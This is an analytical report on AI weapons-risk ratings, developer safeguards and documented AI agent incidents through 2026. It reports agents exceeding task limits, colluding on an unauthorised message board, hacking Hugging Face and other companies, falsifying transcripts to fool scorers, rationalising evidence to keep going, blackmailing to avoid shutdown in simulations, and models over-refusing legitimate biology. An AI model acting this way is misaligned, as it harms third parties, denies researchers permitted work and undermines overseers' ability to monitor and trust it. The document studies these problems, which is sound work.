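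Mythos Preview did so well on most of the objective tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on experts' impressions. The experts praised the model's grasp of published research across several fields, but said it over-complicated its designs and was bad at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could make people with existing expertise more effective but couldn't substitute for that expertise.

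That conclusion is reassuring about teams that lack good judgement, but much less so about teams that need help with only one or two problems. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold in Anthropic's trials, which was enough for the company to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025. Even if the improvement carried over to a real attempt, the added danger would depend on the user's chance of success without AI, which is much higher for an expert than for a beginner.

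### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | How sure Anthropic was about new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Treated as reached | Not reached | Risk low, "with substantial uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Reached | Not reached | "some uncertainty" |

"Treated as reached" means that Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards without being certain that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic found that hard to determine for Mythos Preview, and had less reason to settle the question once the safeguards were in place. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

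The August 2026 Risk Report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July. Anthropic treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. It also corrected its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the company rated the risk as very low in February without knowing about a gap in its classifiers, and now considers the risk at that time to have been low. The models had not become more capable, but the rating also covers their safeguards, so its accuracy depends on how well the company knows its own systems.

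Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts Anthropic's rating of "low, but not negligible" as reasonable for now but disputes much of the reasoning. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI help with known weapons because they could already make them. Mowshowitz replies that making the job much easier still matters. Anthropic also thinks long collaboration with a model adds more risk than a single conversation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks one conversation might be enough for a group stuck on one problem.

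Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably hadn't reached CB-2, but they were less happy with how Anthropic had reached that decision. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. If one specialist in five would discover that the model could do something alarming, a panel of three would miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 51 per cent), and a panel of nine about 13 per cent of the time.

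The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for a biological design task, which would cost $300 to $750 at the wages the reviewers assumed, while the model's text allowance would have cost about $50. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more text, so the reviewers wanted to see whether a larger allowance would raise the score.

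The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological conclusions, whereas METR had tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. The complaint is fair, and it also makes the reviewers' own agreement weaker evidence, because they had to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish.

### The estimate for new weapons

Anthropic also estimated the danger it is least sure about, namely that a well-resourced group develops a new weapon and it is then used. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate multiplies three probabilities. The totals match the ranges if there are ten possible actors.

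| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An actor tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for any of ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The low estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. The high estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, which is 0.2 per cent a year. With ten actors, each probability is about ten times as high.

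The high total is 400 times the low one. The chance of an attempt and the chance of success each contribute a factor of ten to that gap, and the chance of use contributes a factor of four.

The chance of an attempt is the easier of the two to challenge, because there is some evidence about it. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably have offensive biological and chemical programmes. If three of the ten actors are certainly trying, the risk per decade rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 650 with every other figure at its lowest, and from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 14 with the others at their highest. Three may be too many, because a state can run a weapons programme without wanting anything worse than Covid-19. Anything that bad would probably kill its own people as well.

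Mowshowitz thinks 1 to 10 per cent is too low for large states that believed they could succeed. This is a good objection because governments are more likely to start a project that looks feasible. If AI tripled the chance of success, and this tripled the chance of an attempt, the risk would rise ninefold.

He also asks how many actors there are and how often each can try. An actor with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. He thinks 5 to 20 per cent is far too low an estimate for use, especially accidental release. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility without anyone deciding to use it.

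Mowshowitz's broadest objection is to treating 1 in 50 as the high end of the plausible range. Anthropic admits to being very uncertain about this threat, and he argues that it should therefore allow for the possibility that its whole model of the risk is wrong. He wouldn't put the risk as low as 0.2 per cent a year even without AI.

Other forecasts make Anthropic's high figure look less optimistic than he suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 0.3 per cent a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, before making any assumption about AI. Anthropic's 0.2 per cent is for something far worse, so the two estimates are not far apart. Its low figure, 1 in 200,000 a year, is much harder to reconcile with theirs. Righetti covers a different danger, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, but also finds that the damage would be greater if AI helped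 people discover new viruses.

A risk rated "low" can still carry a very large expected loss. Anthropic calculates that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It expects a new weapon to be at least ten times as harmful, although it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. The high estimate, a 0.2 per cent chance of something ten times as bad, carries the same expected damage as a 2 per cent chance of another Covid-19, or twice the loss in Anthropic's example. The low estimate implies a two-hundredth of the loss in that example.

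Only part of that loss would be due to AI. Some states could attempt such a weapon without it, and the estimate doesn't separate their existing chance of success from the amount a model adds. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know the added amount.

### The new wording of CB-2

Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use new weapons. Anthropic then changed the threshold to require that a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, saying this would "better track the threat model of concern".

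Anthropic had explained its reasoning more fully in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. It said that, on a very literal reading of its threshold, that model and many others already gave "significant help" simply by making people more productive. But Anthropic had meant a much larger change, comparable to having a world-leading expert always available, and said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match.

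The new threshold requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. The old one covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19, while the new one includes weapons that would equal it. The emphasis on replacing experts has a precedent in an earlier policy, which described a model that could bring a team of newly qualified biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme.

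Critics object more to a company changing its own rule as its models approach the threshold than to the new definition. In assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the old wording, although the old threshold also required the greater harm. Mowshowitz says companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release something will always find reasons not to count it. He also worries that the new definition covers only one route to danger, and that a model could make new weapons more likely without replacing a scarce expert.

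Anthropic can reasonably defend its timing, since it announced its intention in April. A threshold that nearly any useful model would cross is also useless as a warning. But a threshold is meant to settle the rule before anyone knows which answer will be convenient, and the critics are right that a developer loses some of that benefit by interpreting the rule afterwards.

Anthropic judged that its new model fell short of CB-2, yet it launched Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology questions blocked, so the label made less difference to the safeguards than the argument implies. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this case as a reason to add levels between CB-1 and CB-2. These would be based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks, and CB-2 would remain the red line. Smaller steps would suit the evidence better, because models improve at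 some parts of a project long before they can replace a specialist in all of it. A company would also gain less by redefining any one step.

Crossing a line also has less automatic consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the company has distinguished what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

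### Chemical weapons

CB-1 and CB-2 both cover chemical weapons, but developers have published far less about chemical weapons than about biological ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked two experts in defence against chemical weapons to test how much the model could help with known and new chemical agents. Their impression, like that of the biologists, was that the model was good at pulling together published knowledge but weak at anything that needed a new approach. Anthropic also monitors conversations for chemical risks and blocks the most dangerous requests that have no legitimate use.

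A model's willingness to help is separate from its ability. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic called the risk low but not negligible. The finding shows that a developer can't rely on the model's own refusals, though it doesn't show that the help would have made a weapon possible.

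Developers rank chemical weapons below pandemics mainly because poisons don't spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo's attack killed 14 people, and it would take 500,000 attacks as deadly to match the roughly seven million deaths that countries have reported from Covid-19. A much better-organised chemical attack could kill thousands, as Saddam Hussein's forces did at Halabja in 1988, but that is still far less harm than CB-2 requires.

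This ranking makes sense for worst cases, but as a guide to what is likely to happen, it may neglect chemical weapons, which states and terrorists have used to kill people many times. The threshold for a catastrophe also matters. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a separate definition of catastrophic risk that includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths. Many chemical attacks would meet that definition while falling far short of CB-2, and two or three experts are a small panel for judging them. Amazon's much larger trial found no material uplift for chemical weapons, but it tested only written plans.

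The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, is concerned that AI could help people find new toxic chemicals or new ways to make known ones. It also hopes that AI will help chemists detect such substances and help inspectors verify that states are keeping to the treaty. It held a global conference on the subject in Rabat in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have set up a working group on AI.

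### Government testers and the International AI Safety Report

Government testers offer a partial check on companies that rate their own products. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, for tests that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considered the results in its overall assessment but made the final decision itself. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about real weapons programmes, which companies usually lack, but for the same reason they can't publish everything they find.

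In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that models outscored researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry and were helping people without expertise succeed at some laboratory work. The second finding sounds more worrying than the main result of the Active Site trial, but both could be true, because AI may help beginners with particular tasks without enabling them to finish a whole series of them.

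The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, describes the same uncertainty without giving a rating such as "low". It notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It adds that it is still hard to tell how much practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, hold people back.

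Saying that tests "couldn't rule out" a danger is a much weaker claim than saying they "found" one. If a company's tests can't distinguish a model that would double a novice's chances of success from one that would barely change them, the company may have to treat both as dangerous.

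## How AI systems have acted against their developers' intentions

The ratings for chemical and biological weapons assume a human attacker. The case that AI itself could become the attacker rests mostly on theory, but since July 2026 there has also been a substantial public record of agents breaking into other people's computers. No public case shows an AI system seeking mass casualties or a weapon on its own initiative. In the best-documented cases, agents did harm while working on tasks people had given them.

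METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded the limits of its task and deceived someone about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI admitted five days later that the agents were its own, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. They had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model attacks a practice program and retrieves a piece of data, the "flag", to prove it got in. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

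Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

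The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs accidentally had no permitted solution. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the right answers. But they inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

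In their reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. They reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. OpenAI's training of agents to collaborate in certain cases might explain this behaviour, but that question was outside the investigation's scope. At least one agent refused to take part, and readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong wanted to honour it by name, as people honour Stanislav Petrov.

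Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigation's explanation of the agents' motives is less reliable than its counts. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a minor participant in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May onwards or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems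 after 13 July.

OpenAI deactivated the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents were hostile. Congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter (2026) that OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed the unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated the matter.

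### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 runs. The company found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet.

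| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
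| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised the target as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

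Anthropic tested those beliefs by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same computer output without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic also found "recklessness", meaning that the model was willing to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

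The other models reacted differently. Opus 4.7 had assumed the real company was a legitimate target, and it attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because the model carried on in most reruns.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Few of the runs would have put a model in a comparable position, so this low rate offers limited reassurance. In an Anthropic simulation that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Nobody therefore knows how often they would do the same to a real company.

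Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in the four incidents. But the configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

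Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and it has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Casar was dissatisfied with the company's early answers to Congress, and in September he complained that it had withheld its logs and that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. He also asked whether there had been more than three incidents. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, from January, and released the Mythos 5 transcript.

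### Anthropic's definition of misalignment and its risk rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines misalignment as a hidden feature of a specific computation that a model carries out in a specific situation. Mowshowitz, who quotes the definition, explains that the computation must be one that a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The computation must also influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to.

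Under this definition, a model can be misaligned in one situation and not in another, and its misalignment may never show. A model that schemed and then gave a harmless answer would still count as misaligned if the scheming had influenced the answer, but an honest mistake would not count. Mythos 5's attack on the security company was misaligned if the model twisted the evidence so that it could carry on, but the same break-in would have been an error if the model had sincerely and reasonably taken the internet for a simulation.

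The definition is demanding because nobody yet has the tools to fully understand a model's computations. It may also leave out some dangers. Mowshowitz relays an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI that an AI could carelessly launch many other agents and cause a disaster without being misaligned in this sense.

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so it can stay low despite several real break-ins. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's arguments, taken at face value, would still have supported "very low", but the company chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

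The argument relies largely on the claim that present models are bad at doing harm covertly. Anthropic also reasons that a model would probably have to try several times, and that the company's monitors would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of detection, ten independent attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the attempts aren't independent if the same flaw in a monitor hides all of them, and the chance of detection is close to zero if nobody is monitoring the model.

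Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't notice its own incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The objection is strong because the models had made no effort to hide what they were doing. Anthropic has since added live monitors that it says reliably catch such behaviour, although it found that another new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports METR's more reassuring judgement that the agents of early 2026 couldn't have hidden a large rogue operation from "an active investigation by the company". The July incidents don't contradict that judgement, but they show that the reassurance depends heavily on the company investigating.

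### How much conduct varies between models

Cheating on ordinary tasks is a milder form of the same conduct, and testers can measure it across many models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

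| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also includes most of these figures. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, so a model may have done as few as 125 runs. In that case, Astra and the two Claude models would differ by about four runs. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so a capable agent need not cheat often, even if another from the same company does.

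In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. A low rate doesn't show that a model would behave well under more pressure. Models often failed to admit to cheating when the institute questioned them afterwards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

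The main reason to care about minor cheating is that it may predict worse conduct when more is at stake, an argument Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites some evidence for this from Anthropic research in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### Weapons and mass casualties

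AI systems have come closest to working towards a weapon in Anthropic's tests, where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave a small amount of help with chemical weapons. Anthropic classed this as susceptibility to misuse, so it isn't a case of a model deciding to seek a weapon. Models have behaved in more sinister ways in simulations designed by researchers, where nobody came to harm. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud, and earlier ones in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

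The absence of a real case is good evidence that present models don't commonly look for ways to kill people, since agents now do an enormous amount of work and an attempt would be widely reported. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if killing people helped with a task. The July agents, for example, were taking a computer test, and using a laboratory or a germ would not have raised their scores.

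### Task failures or the feared pattern

On one interpretation, the agents in these incidents had no hostile aim and went wrong while pursuing an assigned task. Developers reward agents for persistence, then give some of them tests that have no honest solution. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was early to describe the Hugging Face attack as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their objectives. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists cheating for reward as a common problem in training, and notes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. If this interpretation is right, the remedies are fairly ordinary. Developers can remove impossible tasks, state the limits clearly, isolate the tests properly and train against cheating.

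The other reading is that harm without hostility fits what MIRI and Bengio expected from a system with almost any goal. In July, agents with the ordinary goal of passing a test collected stolen credentials, recruited one another and falsified records. A LessWrong post recommending the investigation said that "what was predicted has been observed!"

The first reading is right about motive, as far as anyone can tell, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because companies will keep giving agents larger tasks. The second goes beyond the evidence if it implies that the agents wanted power or survival for themselves. Some of them sacrificed their own runs to help the group, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation but consistent with pursuing a shared goal.

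Both sides can accept the same account of July, so only new evidence will settle their disagreement. The most useful evidence would be about how much harm an agent accepts before it gives up on a task. The agent that helped start the Hugging Face attack also vetoed a plan to manipulate people there, which suggests there may be a limit. Whether the agents would have done anything worse was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

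Researchers could also compare how agents behave on solvable and impossible tasks. If the misconduct nearly disappears when an honest solution exists, that would support the first reading. If agents keep collecting access they don't need, or hold on to it after the task is over, that would support the second. Giving agents a clear order to stop would be a similar test. Results so far are mixed, since Mythos 5 ignored strong hints but complied when the evidence was unmistakable.

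It would also help to know what causes this conduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers trace the motives back to training. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one, but more alignment training reduced the problem on a separate test. This favours the view that developers can fix these failures one by one, though it would be convincing only if the improvement held when a model had no reason to think it was being tested.

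## Limits that AI developers place on their own models

Developers can try to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon through how they train it, how they handle users' questions, and whom they allow to use it. They adopted most of these limits voluntarily. Nearly all of them depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so they offer much less protection once anyone can download it.

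### Refusals and training data

The simplest measure is to reward the model during training for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. This needs no extra software, but the model often has to guess why someone is asking. Reflection AI reports that its open-weight model, Beam, refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These averages cover many kinds of harm, not only weapons.

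Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated tasks. It also held up much better than other safeguards against later attempts to train the models on the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for instance in web search results.

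A training data filter strict enough to remove everything relevant to a weapon would also remove virology that doctors need. Filters can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic meant to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data. According to Mowshowitz, the company admitted in its August 2026 Risk Report that a misconfigured filter had let them through for several generations of models. A filter for biology could fail in the same way.

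### Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 cover far more of biology than those it introduced in 2025, which blocked a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow, prepares examples that follow them and trains the classifier on those examples. When the classifier detects restricted biology, the user still gets an answer, but from Opus 5, which is weaker at biology.

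A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and someone who gets the model to comply still has to get past the classifier, which some people manage to do. Mowshowitz notes that Britain's AI Security Institute is much better than Anthropic's other testers at finding new weaknesses in the company's classifiers, and he doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what attackers could find. Anthropic pays outsiders who report general ways round its defences. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods and for leaked login details.

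Most of the people stopped by even an accurate classifier are innocent, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of such requests but also stops 1 per cent of the rest. For every dangerous request it caught, it would stop about 1,000 harmless ones. That is a good reason to pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of banning the person who made it.

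### Fable, Mythos and vetted access

Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards in the areas they work in. The arrangement began with Mythos 5, which Anthropic first gave to a small group of companies that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The arrangement now has two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, which Anthropic describes in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

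Vetting uses evidence that a classifier doesn't have, such as whether the person works for a laboratory with a published record and good security. Before exempting users from its classifiers, Anthropic checks whether their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and protects its information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering their safety and security controls.

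Vetting is weakest against trusted insiders, such as the suspected anthrax attacker of 2001. It also excludes honest scientists because of where they work. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

The tiers also go out of date quickly. On a protein-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Protein design is ordinary medical research, but the result shows how soon an ability that Anthropic reserves for its top tier can appear in the tier below. Anthropic therefore has to restrict biology on its Opus and Sonnet models too.

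The misuse described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case in which someone tried to copy a stronger model's abilities. This may mean that the tighter controls on the stronger models, Fable and Mythos, worked. But those models were available for only part of the period the report covers, and people may not have needed them for what they were doing.

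### The cost to legitimate science

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measured how often several models refused legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0 per cent, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a set designed to reveal excessive refusals, so a biologist would probably see fewer refusals in ordinary work. A university that built its own tool on one of the Claude models couldn't undo these refusals, because they happened before its software received an answer.

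A Claude Opus model distinguished risky biology from harmless biology to some extent. On matched questions about the same topics, it blocked dual-use versions 55.3 percentage points more often than benign ones. But it may also have blocked a lot of harmless work. When Mahato tested Opus with two added filters on 104 new pairs of questions, he could not show that either combination stayed within a limit of 20 per cent for blocking benign questions. The upper bounds on that rate were 51.8 and 40.9 per cent.

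Fable 5 was an extreme case: Anthropic launched it with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned that the system would reroute their questions. Anthropic had expected complaints, but says that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

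In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the benefit went to students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable for research. It is difficult to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones because useful medicine can start with something harmful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

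Researchers without access to Mythos may be at a large disadvantage. In Anthropic's tests, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. A laboratory that had to make and test 100 designs to get about 12 successes might need only 25 with Mythos 5.1. If the project is a treatment, the safeguard delays it, and nobody has estimated how the harm from that delay compares with the harm the safeguard prevents.

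### Eleven months without classifiers

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers to help train them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. The same fault stopped the system from recording suspicious requests, so nobody could review them at the time.

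Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tested the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible dual-use content.

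This is fairly good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests. The random sample was also small. If 19 of the 378 test transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In a separate incident, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

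These failures show that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss a larger problem, which is the traffic it never checks. If a classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 95 per cent of traffic, about five times as many dangerous requests get through unchecked as get through because of its errors. According to The Next Web, no other developer has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies have similar gaps.

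### Bans, theft and withheld models

When monitoring reveals misuse, a developer can ban the account, as Anthropic did with the five scientists whose biological research it described in September. A ban ends that person's access and may give investigators useful information, but it comes after the model has helped. The person can also switch to another company's model, and determined groups may have many accounts. Anthropic says that rivals that practice distillation, which means training on its models' answers to copy their abilities, often use thousands of fake accounts.

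Monitoring also requires records, which many customers don't want a developer to keep. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. A new system will let business customers store this data on their own cloud infrastructure. Automated checks will still run there, but the customer will do any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but a company may have to investigate its own staff.

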